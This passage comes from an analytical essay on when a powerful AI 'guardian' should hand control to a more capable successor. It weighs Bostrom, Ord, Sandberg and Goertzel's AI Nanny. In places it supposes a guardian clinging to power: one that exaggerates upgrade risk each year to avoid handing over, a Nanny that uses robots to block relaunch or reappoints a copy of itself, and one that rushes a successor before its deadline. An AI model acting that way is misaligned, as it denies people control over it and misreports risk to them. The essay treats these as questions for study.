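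This warning depends on the expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without much changing how space looks. If so, an empty sky is weaker evidence that nobody is on the way. The estimate of the aliens' speed would also be less reliable, because it depends on our not seeing them.

### Whether anyone is coming

The hard steps are the most disputed part of the model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the assumptions behind them and offers an alternative in which humans, or something like them, were more likely to evolve. The paper does not claim to have disproved the hard steps. If the alternative is right, Hanson and colleagues lose their basis for n and our earliness is much less puzzling, but other civilisations might be more common.

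*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a model without hard steps, in which each galaxy has the same small chance per year of launching something that spreads and makes other galaxies uninhabitable, such as self-copying probes. At a tenth of the speed of light, these would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would have been enough. So either launches are extremely rare, or we live in a region that none have reached yet.

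Our own existence doesn't tell us how full the universe is, because any observers must live in a gap. The answer depends on how we reason from the fact that we are observers, and Kipping notes that philosophers don't agree on how to do this. One view, the self-indication assumption, gives a hypothesis more weight in proportion to the number of observers like us it implies. This favours a universe that is about 63% full. His equations then imply that a galaxy in a gap has a few chances in 10 billion of being reached each year. This is about the same as in the slower version of the grabby aliens model, so the long timescales don't depend on the hard steps.

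It is also quite possible that no other civilisation will ever reach the guardian. Hanson and colleagues estimate how common grabby civilisations are by treating humanity as a typical starting point for one, which assumes that others exist. Supporters of the hard-steps model generally think that human-like life is exceedingly rare in the observable universe. Planets around small, long-lived stars may also be poor places for life, which would make it less surprising that we appeared so early. Even if the universe contains many civilisations, the guardian might never meet one, because the expansion of space prevents those far enough away from ever reaching us.

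### Compared with the length of a wait

The table gives the chance of each event during two of the best waits from Binder's model, 193 years and 14,700 years. The last row uses the slower version of the grabby aliens model.

| Event | During 193 years | During 14,700 years | What a successor might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption over 1,000 cubic km | 1% | 58% | Little, if there is enough stored food |
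| Asteroid of 5 km or more | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 400 | Little, if the guardian can deflect it |
| Supernova within 20 parsecs | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 27,000 | Better predictions |
| Meeting a grabby civilisation | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 130,000 | Strength, if the guardian is still waiting |

The Sun is the only one of these threats with a known deadline, and research is unlikely to need anything close to a billion years. Eruptions, asteroids and supernovae are state risks, but a successor would probably reduce them too little to affect the timing of an upgrade. Natural vacuum decay gives no reason to hurry. Other civilisations are too remote to affect the next upgrade. The threat from them is about 5 in 10 billion a year, so it would outweigh the benefit of another year of research only if that year lowered the upgrade risk by less than that.

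Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis is wrong may be much larger. With numbers this small, the guardian should therefore worry more about a mistake in its estimate. Suppose it puts its total hazard at 2 in 10 billion a year, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has missed something that makes the true figure 1 in 100,000. Its average hazard is then about 1 in 100 million a year, 50 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. If research lowers the upgrade risk by 10% a year, this higher hazard shortens the best wait from 193 years to about 154. By studying the Earth and the sky more closely, which is much safer than upgrading, the guardian might be able to wait some of those years after all.

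## The cost of delay in lost galaxies

Even a guardian that never suffers a disaster loses something by waiting. Stars are burning fuel that nobody is using, and the expansion of space is carrying galaxies beyond the reach of any ship. The third premise of the argument for patience is that waiting sacrifices little of what the guardian values. If the guardian wants humanity's descendants to fill the universe with good lives, and needs a successor to bring that about, these losses count against every year it waits.

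### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives are lost through delay. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 (10 trillion) stars. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Each century of delay would then lose about 10^23 lives, or more than 10 trillion a second.

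The figure is far higher if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumes that machinery around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. The machinery around one star could therefore run 10^25 minds, and machinery across the supercluster could run 10^38. Each second of delay would then mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, even though delay loses galaxies. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of what they could support, while a catastrophe that prevents expansion loses all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If galaxies were usable for only a billion years, 10 million years would be 1% of the total.

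Writers now often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the larger of these losses, the one from failed expansion. The EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* suggests keeping the phrase for the loss from delayed expansion and calling the loss from failed expansion "astronomical stakes".

Bostrom counts every second of unused starlight as lives lost for good, but a civilisation that arrived later might make up most of the loss. Ord notes in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their whole lives, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so if a later civilisation could get its energy from black holes, a year of wasted light would reduce the energy available from the star by less than one part in 500 billion.

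### Three galaxies a year

No later civilisation can make up for the loss of a galaxy that has moved out of reach. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding faster and faster, so light that leaves the Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

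The edge of the affectable universe, about 16.5 billion light years away, moves inwards relative to the galaxies by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is roughly three galaxies.

At that rate, a delay of a million years loses 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years loses 2%, and a billion years loses about 20%. In 150 billion years, nobody starting from here will be able to reach anything except the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, our own small cluster, which gravity holds together. The percentages lost are almost the same for slower ships, down to about 2% of the speed of light, although slower ships reach far fewer galaxies to begin with. Ord (2020) concludes in *The precipice* that such losses don't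 call for "a desperate rush", because what matters is the share of our potential that we lose.

All this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Ord says that current measurements fit this assumption but don't yet exclude the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies our descendants could reach, and delay would put fewer of them out of reach. If dark energy grew denser instead, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, which would give every civilisation a deadline.

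### What a thousand years has to buy

A wait of 1,000 years loses one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies. To make up for that loss, it has to lower the upgrade risk by about 1 in 5 million, or 0.00002 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.99998%. At Ord's rate, lowering the risk by a full percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, which is above Bostrom's minimum of 10 million.

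Three thousand galaxies may seem a lot to give up for such a small improvement. But a failed upgrade could lose all 20 billion of them. Removing a 1 in 5 million chance of that saves 4,000 galaxies on average, slightly more than the wait costs. (The two numbers would match if Ord's figures weren't rounded.)

In Binder's model, losing a fixed fraction of the galaxies every year has the same effect on the best wait as an equal yearly chance of losing them all. Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion a year equals 2 in 10 billion, the lowest hazard in the earlier table. As in that table, the best wait for an otherwise perfectly safe guardian is therefore 193 years if research lowers the upgrade risk by 10% a year, and 14,700 years if it lowers the risk by only 0.1% a year.

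Almost any real danger matters more to the length of the best wait than the lost galaxies do. With a hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year and the faster rate of research, the best wait is 85 years, and counting the lost galaxies shortens it by less than two hours.

The loss of galaxies is a reason for the guardian to stop waiting only when its research is reducing the risk extremely slowly. Suppose the upgrade risk has fallen to 1% and the guardian faces no other hazard. It should then continue its research as long as it expects to halve the remaining risk within about 35 million years.

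A successor could also fall short without failing completely. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises Bostrom's rule of thumb that people trying to benefit humanity as a whole should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe. It gives the example of a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation 5% worse ever after. Following the rule would mean choosing this government, although it does more harm than good. If a hasty upgrade produced a successor whose flawed goals made the whole future 5% worse, the loss would equal about 250 million years of delay.

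### Sending ships before the upgrade

The calculation so far assumes that expansion into space waits for the successor, but a guardian could start expanding now and upgrade later. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability at which a wise singleton could take over much of the accessible universe. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, defines "wise" as patient and alert to existential risks. A guardian would be far above this threshold, which seems low because human intelligence would already be enough for a singleton with no opponents.

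The ships would be self-copying probes. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, report from earlier work that one solar system has enough resources to launch probes towards a sizeable part of the visible universe. Each probe would need few resources and little time at its destination before others could set out from there. Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, expects that such probes could fill the Milky Way in less than a million years and the Local Group in 20 million.

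Once a colony exists in a distant galaxy, the expansion of space can no longer put that galaxy's resources out of reach. A less capable guardian manages them until the successor arrives. Bostrom argues in his 2012 paper on existential risk that such a period matters little, because an expanding civilisation needs billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually have. How well it uses the first few matters far less than how well it uses the rest, and he counts a delay of several million years as "brief". A successor that arrived 10,000 years after the first launch would still be in time to manage almost all of the resources.

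The successor might still design much faster ships. If ships keep up a constant speed, the number of galaxies they can reach grows with the cube of that speed, so ships travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach nearly eight times as many as ships travelling at 50%. Sandberg and colleagues' estimates of reachable matter imply a larger difference, about 36 times. This is a good reason to want a more capable guardian eventually, but not to hurry, because the faster ships could overtake the slower ones and would lose little of their reach by leaving 1,000 years later.

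### Colonies that grow apart

Expanding first has a serious drawback, because the guardian can't supervise its colonies closely. A colony four light years away waits eight years for the answer to a question. If its mind runs a thousand times faster than a human one, it does 8,000 years' worth of human thought in that time. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation the size of a supercluster.

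The guardian would also have to upgrade every colony separately. It could send the successor's design by radio, which travels faster than any ship. A message sent 1,000 years after a ship that travels at 99% of the speed of light would catch it about 99,000 years later. By Ord's figures, a message sent within about 165 million years of the launch could still overtake every such ship.

Each colony that receives the message has to decide whether it is genuine and whether the upgrade is safe, which is harder than delivering the message. If the colonies adapt the design to their own circumstances, the risks add up as they do over a long series of upgrades, and one failure could leave the neighbouring colonies facing a rival more intelligent than themselves. The colonies could avoid this by installing an identical design without question, but then a single flaw or forged message would corrupt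 them all.

A colony's goals could change even without an upgrade. Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift so far that its original aims fail, in which case we might be tempted to say it had not survived. Digital goals are easier to preserve than human traditions, because machines can compare many copies and correct errors. But two colonies with identical goals could interpret them differently after a million years in different surroundings.

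Colonies that disagree could bring back the race pressure that the guardian had removed. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a humanity that has split into competing factions and may be unable to reunite. The factions might fight wars or waste resources racing to claim new territory. A colony might also upgrade before it was ready, for fear that a neighbour would do so first.

The likelihood of such conflict is disputed. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres, calls the "Hobbesian picture" of life in space largely flawed and warns that people could delay expansion by taking such arguments too seriously. Because a guardian's colonies would all start with the same goals, they should at least be more likely to stay at peace than independent human ones.

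Sandberg and colleagues think decisions made before launch could last even after colonies lose contact, especially if the decisions are partly self-enforcing. This helps only if the decisions are right. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Will the Driving Force for Space Exploration Be a Religious Cult?* (2024), Olson says that anyone launching such probes must first be close to certain of their philosophy, because "it's no good changing your mind" later. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly lists space settlement among the events that could permanently fix the future's values or institutions. It suggests, among other measures, a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources beyond the Earth.

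An early launch is therefore a lot like an upgrade, since both commit the guardian to goals that it may be unable to correct. Launching 1,000 years sooner also saves only one in 5 million galaxies, so the guardian should wait if an early launch adds more than a 1 in 5 million chance that the colonies ruin everything by turning against one another. If aligning the successor takes a few thousand years, the guardian should probably delay both the upgrade and the expansion until then. But over a wait of 100 million years, early expansion would save 2% of the galaxies and might be worth some risk.

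Colonies would also protect humanity against disasters confined to one planet. But the guardian could get much of this protection from bases within the solar system, which radio signals can reach in hours, so it would have far less reason to worry about drift.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation could even gain by waiting, and offer this as a possible explanation of why we see no aliens. Under their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation, advanced civilisations may have gathered resources long ago and now be sleeping until the universe gets colder.

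The argument depends on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. A computer can avoid most erasures by making its steps reversible, but it still has to erase something when it corrects errors. The cheapest place to get rid of the resulting heat is the coldest one available, which will eventually be empty space. Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor roughly 10^30 times colder, and a given amount of energy will then pay for 10^30 times as many erasures.

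If this is right, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computing in the far future than the whole observable universe could today. A guardian that saved its energy until then would gain far more computing than it lost from galaxies moving out of reach. The gain would still be enormous in practice, though smaller, because quantum effects begin to limit error correction well before the temperature reaches its floor.

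Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer can put the disorder from erased bits into anything that is not yet completely disordered, instead of sending its heat into empty space. For example, a hot object and a cold one can drive an engine that erases errors and leaves the waste in the cold object. The engine works until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of bits it can erase doesn't depend on how cold space is.

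The universe is still full of such temperature differences. Bennett and colleagues therefore see no reason for a civilisation to wait while it still has matter to take control of or differences to use up. Even after it runs out of both, it could build containers around some of the radiation in space and use that too. They conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to control as much of it as possible.

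Their reply is convincing about when to spend resources, but it hardly changes when a guardian should upgrade. It removes the benefit of staying dormant for the next trillion years, but it doesn't make resources the guardian has already secured lose value before a successor is ready. The extra reason to expand makes every galaxy more valuable, but the share of galaxies lost each year is still one part in 5 billion.

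### Guardians with other values

The case for patience so far assumes that a good life counts equally whenever it is lived, and that twice as many good lives are twice as good. Bostrom says in *Astronomical Waste* that both assumptions can be relaxed to some extent. A guardian that completely rejects either one could reach a very different answer.

If the guardian values only people who already exist, the trillions of potential lives lost each second don't count. Existing people might still want the galaxies for themselves. Eight billion people could have two and a half galaxies each, and a 1,000-year delay would shrink each share by one part in 5 million. Bostrom notes that extra wealth adds little to the happiness of today's rich, although future technology might turn it into longer lives and greater mental powers.

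These people care far more about whether they live long enough to receive anything. Bostrom concludes that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first. If the guardian can already keep people alive indefinitely, his 2012 paper suggests that they too can be patient, because the amount of life available to them then depends on their resources and not on how soon they start. If it can't, it has a strong reason to hurry, separate from the loss of galaxies.

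A guardian that discounts the future, valuing each year a little less than the one before, also has a reason to hurry. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, anything that happens in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is worth practically nothing today. Losing distant galaxies therefore hardly matters to this guardian, but each year of delay makes everything the successor will ever do worth 0.1% less, which is 5 million times the yearly loss in galaxies.

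Here are the results of Binder's model for guardians with different values, assuming the upgrade risk starts at 50%, research lowers it by 10% a year and there is no other hazard.

| What the guardian values | Yearly cost of waiting | Upgrade risk to accept | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future lives equally | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in a billion | 193 years |
| The future, discounted at 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 39 years |
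| The future, discounted at 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 9% | 17 years |
| Modest aims that it has already met | Nothing | None | No need to upgrade |

Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why an advanced civilisation would have a very low discount rate. People sensibly discount a reward they may not live to receive, but this matters less once a civilisation has made itself safe. It may also make sense to discount money without discounting happiness. Finally, a mind that runs on a computer could slow down or pause, so that a long wait would feel short. This wouldn't help a guardian much, because the people it protects would still live at normal speed.

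The guardian might also have modest aims. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, with little suffering and no war. Most people would intuitively think this has much of the value of the best possible future, and few would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something even better. A guardian that shared these intuitions would need only a tiny part of one galaxy, so it would lose almost nothing as other galaxies moved out of reach.

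Such a guardian would also have less to gain from a successor. If it already provided 99% of the value that a successor could, it should refuse any upgrade with more than a 1% chance of destroying everything. Sandberg and colleagues warn that staying at home is risky if more expansive civilisations exist, but a guardian with modest aims could send out ships only for defence.

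## The people under the guardian's care, and a fixed date for handing over

Even a guardian with aims modest enough to ignore distant galaxies has to consider that people are dying. About 170,000 people now die every day. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is about what would be best for people alive today only. In it, the best choice is often to launch superintelligence within a few years, even at a high risk. But this depends largely on how fast people are dying, and a guardian may have cured most of what kills them.

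### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 1 in 1,400 a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If a superintelligence could keep everyone at that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose humanity had to launch superintelligence now or never, and a failed launch would kill everyone. If the chance of failure is x, launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. Launching gives more years if x is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average person's life, the limit falls to 33%.

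When readers discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom denied that this makes a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy rises whenever the risk is lower than that, and people don't always want to maximize it. For example, few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

The choice is also rarely between now and never. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, which brings the risk down to 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is only eight months. As in Binder's model, very fast and very slow research both shorten the wait. Starting from 50%, the best wait is four years if research halves the risk every year. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, people are dying too fast for any wait to be worthwhile.

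In a more detailed model, safety research is fastest just after researchers get a finished system to study, and then slows. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The table gives the best pause in this version, both with today's death rate and with one that drops to 1 in 1,400 a year before launch.

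| Risk at the start | Today's death rate | Lower death rate | Lower death rate, more patient people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 34 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 25 years | 41 years |

At today's death rate, the best pause lasted a few months or a few years for most of the starting risks and rates of progress that Bostrom tried. Pauses of 1.3 and 6.3 years keep appearing because research slows at those points.

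With the lower death rate, launching no longer makes anyone live longer, but people still don't wait forever, because the model assumes that life would be better after a successful launch and that people discount the future. They accept a lot of risk to get that better life soon. If the risk starts at 80%, it is still about 26% after 18 years and 19% after 34.

A guardian might never get the early burst of progress. It would need a finished successor to study, and an unfinished or untested one might escape from the guardian's laboratory.

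### When nobody grows old

Suppose a guardian has already brought the death rate down to 1 in 1,400 a year. In a population of eight billion, about 16,000 people would still die every day. A successor that made life ten times safer would raise average life expectancy from 1,400 years to 14,000. If the guardian had to choose now or never, upgrading would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 90%.

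But if the upgrade risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by 10% a year, the guardian should wait about 44 years, until the risk is 0.6%. At today's death rate, the same starting risk and research justified a wait of only nine years.

The guardian may be able to save some of the remaining lives without upgrading. Several readers asked why the paper ignored cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics, or in medicine that extends life, would lengthen the wait that is best for people alive today. He added that if people became safe both individually and collectively, a much slower pace would be in their interests. A guardian exists to make people safe in both ways, and if it could preserve the few it couldn't cure, even they could wait for a successor.

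The guardian can't so easily remove the difference between a good life and a better one. If nobody dies at all, Bostrom's formula for the risk to accept simplifies to

p* = d(1 − q)/(d + g)

where d is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the rate at which research lowers the upgrade risk, and q is the quality of life under the guardian as a fraction of its quality under a successor. With a starting risk of 50% and g at 10%, the best waits are:

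| Life under a successor | Discount rate of 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 85 years | 63 years | 54 years |
| Twice as good | 46 years | 24 years | 15 years |
| Ten times as good | 40 years | 18 years | 9 years |

Impatience among the people in its care makes the guardian hurry. They will live for centuries anyway, so they are waiting only for a better life, and impatient people want that sooner. Impatience has the opposite effect when a launch would only lengthen lives, because people who discount the future care less about extra centuries and are less willing to risk dying now to get them.

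Bostrom shows that even an infinitely better life wouldn't justify upgrading however high the risk. With q at zero and a discount rate of 3%, the guardian should wait nearly eight years, until the risk has fallen to 23%.

Impatience becomes dangerous when research is slow. If research lowers the risk by only 0.1% a year, people discount at 3% a year, and life under a successor would be twice as good, then under the formula the guardian upgrades after 33 years, at a 48% risk of killing everyone. Nobody is dying in this example, so the gamble comes entirely from impatience. A guardian has a good reason to overrule it. At 3% a year, a person values a happy year a century from now at about 5% of a happy year today, but she will be just as glad of it when it comes. An impatient person could also choose to sleep through the wait, if the guardian can preserve and revive people safely.

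Some people lose more than others by waiting. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the optimal wait. Curing ageing removes most of the difference between old and young. But someone in severe pain that only a successor could relieve would still lose far more by waiting than her neighbours, who would gain much less from the upgrade but share the risk that it fails.

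### The people left out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations, whose interests Bostrom's earlier work brought to wide attention. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves the wider analysis for future work. Häggström calls the acknowledgement a kind of "deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to disown any reckless policy by saying it was only the result of a calculation, while people in power use that calculation to justify rushing ahead.

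Readers on LessWrong made similar complaints. Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive today want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader, habryka, said that almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people could be one part of a fuller moral view and deserve study on their own, though he doesn't think existing people are all that matters. He said that people's concern for their children favours delay, but their concern for their parents favours speed. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Habryka accepted this, but answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether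 there are any.

Habryka is right about that, and even a little concern for the future changes the results a lot. One reader recalculated the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research that cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about another thousand years.

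A guardian's people can wait much longer for the same sacrifice. Suppose they live for 1,400 years and would live for 14,000 under a successor. The guardian should wait 44 years if it considers only their interests, and 193 years if it values all future lives equally and the only other loss is lost galaxies. The longer wait would lower these people's life expectancy by about 8% and reduce the upgrade risk from 0.6% to about 2 in a billion. So the conflict between present and future people, which is severe in Bostrom's paper, may be fairly mild under a guardian that has cured ageing.

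Even selfish people might prefer the longer wait. Another reader pointed out that a failed launch could do worse than kill everyone, for example by leaving people in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models include no outcome worse than death, so they overstate the risk that selfish people should accept.

Häggström also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but that a solid majority should agree before anyone takes such a risk. A guardian could easily hold a vote before upgrading. But the voters would depend on the guardian for most of what they knew about the risk, and a majority could vote to risk the lives of the rest.

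### A nanny with a 200-year term

A guardian's makers could also decide in advance when it must give up power. Goertzel's AI Nanny, proposed in 2011, would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have surveillance systems and robots, along with instructions to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and to block technologies that threatened its work.

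Besides being inhibited from rapidly raising its own intelligence, the guardian would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it had misunderstood its goals.

The name "AI Nanny" comes from the idea that a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. Humanity would use the time to work out how to create far more powerful AI safely. Goertzel chose 200 years for convenience and calls the number somewhat arbitrary, but he wants the period to end because he considers a permanent or very long restriction on new technology undesirable. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would hold off superintelligence forever.

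If researchers had a safe successor after 20 years, Goertzel would still have everyone wait the other 180, since people wouldn't be dying and would be having a good time. But if the Nanny couldn't prevent accidents, and 1 in 1,400 people died each year, about 12% of the people alive in year 20 would die before year 200. The wait would also be unnecessary, because an instruction to hand over *within* 200 years would let the Nanny do it sooner.

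### Year 199

Suppose that by year 199 nobody has a successor they trust. Research has lowered the upgrade risk by 1% a year, from 50% to about 7%. Another 200 years at the same rate would bring it below 1%. If all other dangers amount to 1 in 100,000 a year, the extra wait would add only about a 0.2% chance of disaster. Waiting is clearly better, but the Nanny has to give up control next year.

Goertzel proposes launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. He doesn't explain who would do this. The Nanny is strongly inhibited from changing its goals, which include the deadline. People might try to relaunch it themselves, but the Nanny controls the robots and has orders to stop anything that interferes with its goals. A second Nanny no more intelligent than the first also wouldn't meet the requirement to hand over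 to a more intelligent AI.

People might well oppose a handover that carried a 7% risk of disaster. The Nanny would then have one instruction to give up control and another not to act against a strong majority, and Goertzel's sketch doesn't rank them.

The Nanny's instructions don't specify how much more intelligent the next AI must be, so it could hand over to a slightly improved version of itself, with the same goals and a new 200-year term. That would probably be the safest choice in year 199, because a small step is easier to get right than a large one. But the date was meant to ensure that the restriction on technology would end, and if each Nanny did the same, it never would.

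The deadline could do harm long before year 199. A Nanny that has to hand over by year 200 needs a successor ready by then, so it may spend its last decades hurrying to finish the best one it can. The deadline its makers set gives it a reason to cut corners even though it has no rivals.

### A date or a test

Bostrom compares a pause of fixed length with a rule that responds to safety tests. In his model, the new system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run an imperfect test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. Under the best rule, the system launches early after a series of passes and later after failures.

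If research progresses as in the earlier table, the average wait under the best rule is 1.4 years for a system whose risk started at 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose risk started at 99%. A fixed pause would be the same length for both. The tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1, and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

If research in the middle years is twice as fast, testing also shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk at launch then rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off because they wait so much less.

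Testing helped in all eight versions of the model, by 0.06% to 3.6%. It could not hurt, because anyone following the best rule can ignore the test results. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

The gains from a flexible date could be much larger for a guardian that doesn't know how fast its research will go. Suppose the upgrade risk starts at 50%, and research is equally likely to lower it by 10% a year or by 0.1% a year. After 200 years, the risk is one in a billion in the first case and 41% in the second, so a fixed handover in year 200 has about a 20% chance of ending in disaster. A guardian that measured its own progress could upgrade around year 200 in the first case and wait for thousands of years in the second.

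The main argument for a fixed date is that without one the guardian may rule forever. The risk of upgrading never reaches zero, so there is always a case for one more year of research. Bostrom compares this kind of delay to that of a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. When launch day comes, people think "not today", and they think the same on the next date they set.

Delay could also go on forever without any weakness of will. This would happen if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting for decades, because once those decades had passed, others like them would be in charge and would prefer to wait again. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it under a single dominant actor. A guardian is such an actor, and if it has cured ageing, everyone it protects is young and healthy enough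 to wait.

The paper's basic model sets a level of risk at which to launch, and a year of research brings the risk closer to that level. If the best wait is three years now, it will therefore be two years when people repeat the calculation next year. One reader thought the answer would still be three years, leading to endless delay, because the people alive then will have just as long to live.

A guardian could protect itself against endless delay by committing in advance to upgrade when the risk falls to a certain level. It then can't keep changing the standard, and it doesn't have to upgrade too early if research is slow. The weak point is the estimate of the risk, because a guardian that didn't want to give up power could exaggerate the danger every year, and few people could prove it wrong.

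A date might work better as a time for review. Some laws expire after a set number of years unless a parliament renews them. A guardian's authority could similarly lapse every 50 years unless people voted to extend it after hearing the evidence about its successor. Year 199 would then lead to a vote instead of a forced handover. But the vote would mean little unless people could safely refuse to extend the guardian's authority, and a world without a guardian would soon have rival AI projects again.

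### What the makers have to solve first

All these arrangements assume that somebody can build a safe Nanny. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Before it takes control of the world's robots, for example, the Nanny must understand what makes a death involuntary and what people would oppose if they knew about it.

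Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that improves itself and keeps its friendly goals. He thinks keeping goals through self-improvement is the harder problem, and that the Nanny avoids it as long as it stays roughly the same.

He and his critics could both be right. The makers can leave successor alignment to the Nanny, but they have to give the Nanny the right goals before they switch it on, quite possibly while racing other projects. The Nanny's 200 years come too late to help with that. If the makers succeed, much of the work on the successor will already be done, and the Nanny may need far less time than they gave it.

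## What can go wrong in a guardian that stays as it is

Goertzel expects his Nanny to keep its goals as long as it stays roughly the same, and the fourth premise of the argument for patience assumes the same of a guardian. The best case for this assumption is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought. They argue that an institution run by AIs could pursue almost any goals faithfully for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The AIs would only need to be about as capable as people, so a guardian would be more than capable enough.

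### Five copies of every bit

A written constitution can last for centuries, but it can't settle cases that its writers never imagined. Forethought suggests instead storing a whole mind that understands the goals in detail. Whenever a hard case comes up, the institution restarts the mind from its stored state and asks it for a ruling. Preserving the goals then means preserving the data that encodes the mind.

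Bits in computer memory occasionally flip between one and zero. In a discussion of the Forethought report, Finnveden took an error rate for ordinary memory and calculated that a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. But if the computer keeps five copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, an error becomes permanent only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. A petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) then has a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With three copies, it would accumulate about a million errors over the same period.

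Finnveden would keep five of these archives in different places, 25 copies in all, so that some survive fires and earthquakes. Storing that many copies would be cheap for a few crucial minds, though expensive for everything a civilisation knows.

Computers can protect their calculations in much the same way, by doing each step on several machines and using the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a trillion steps to a million trillion takes about 50% more hardware per step.

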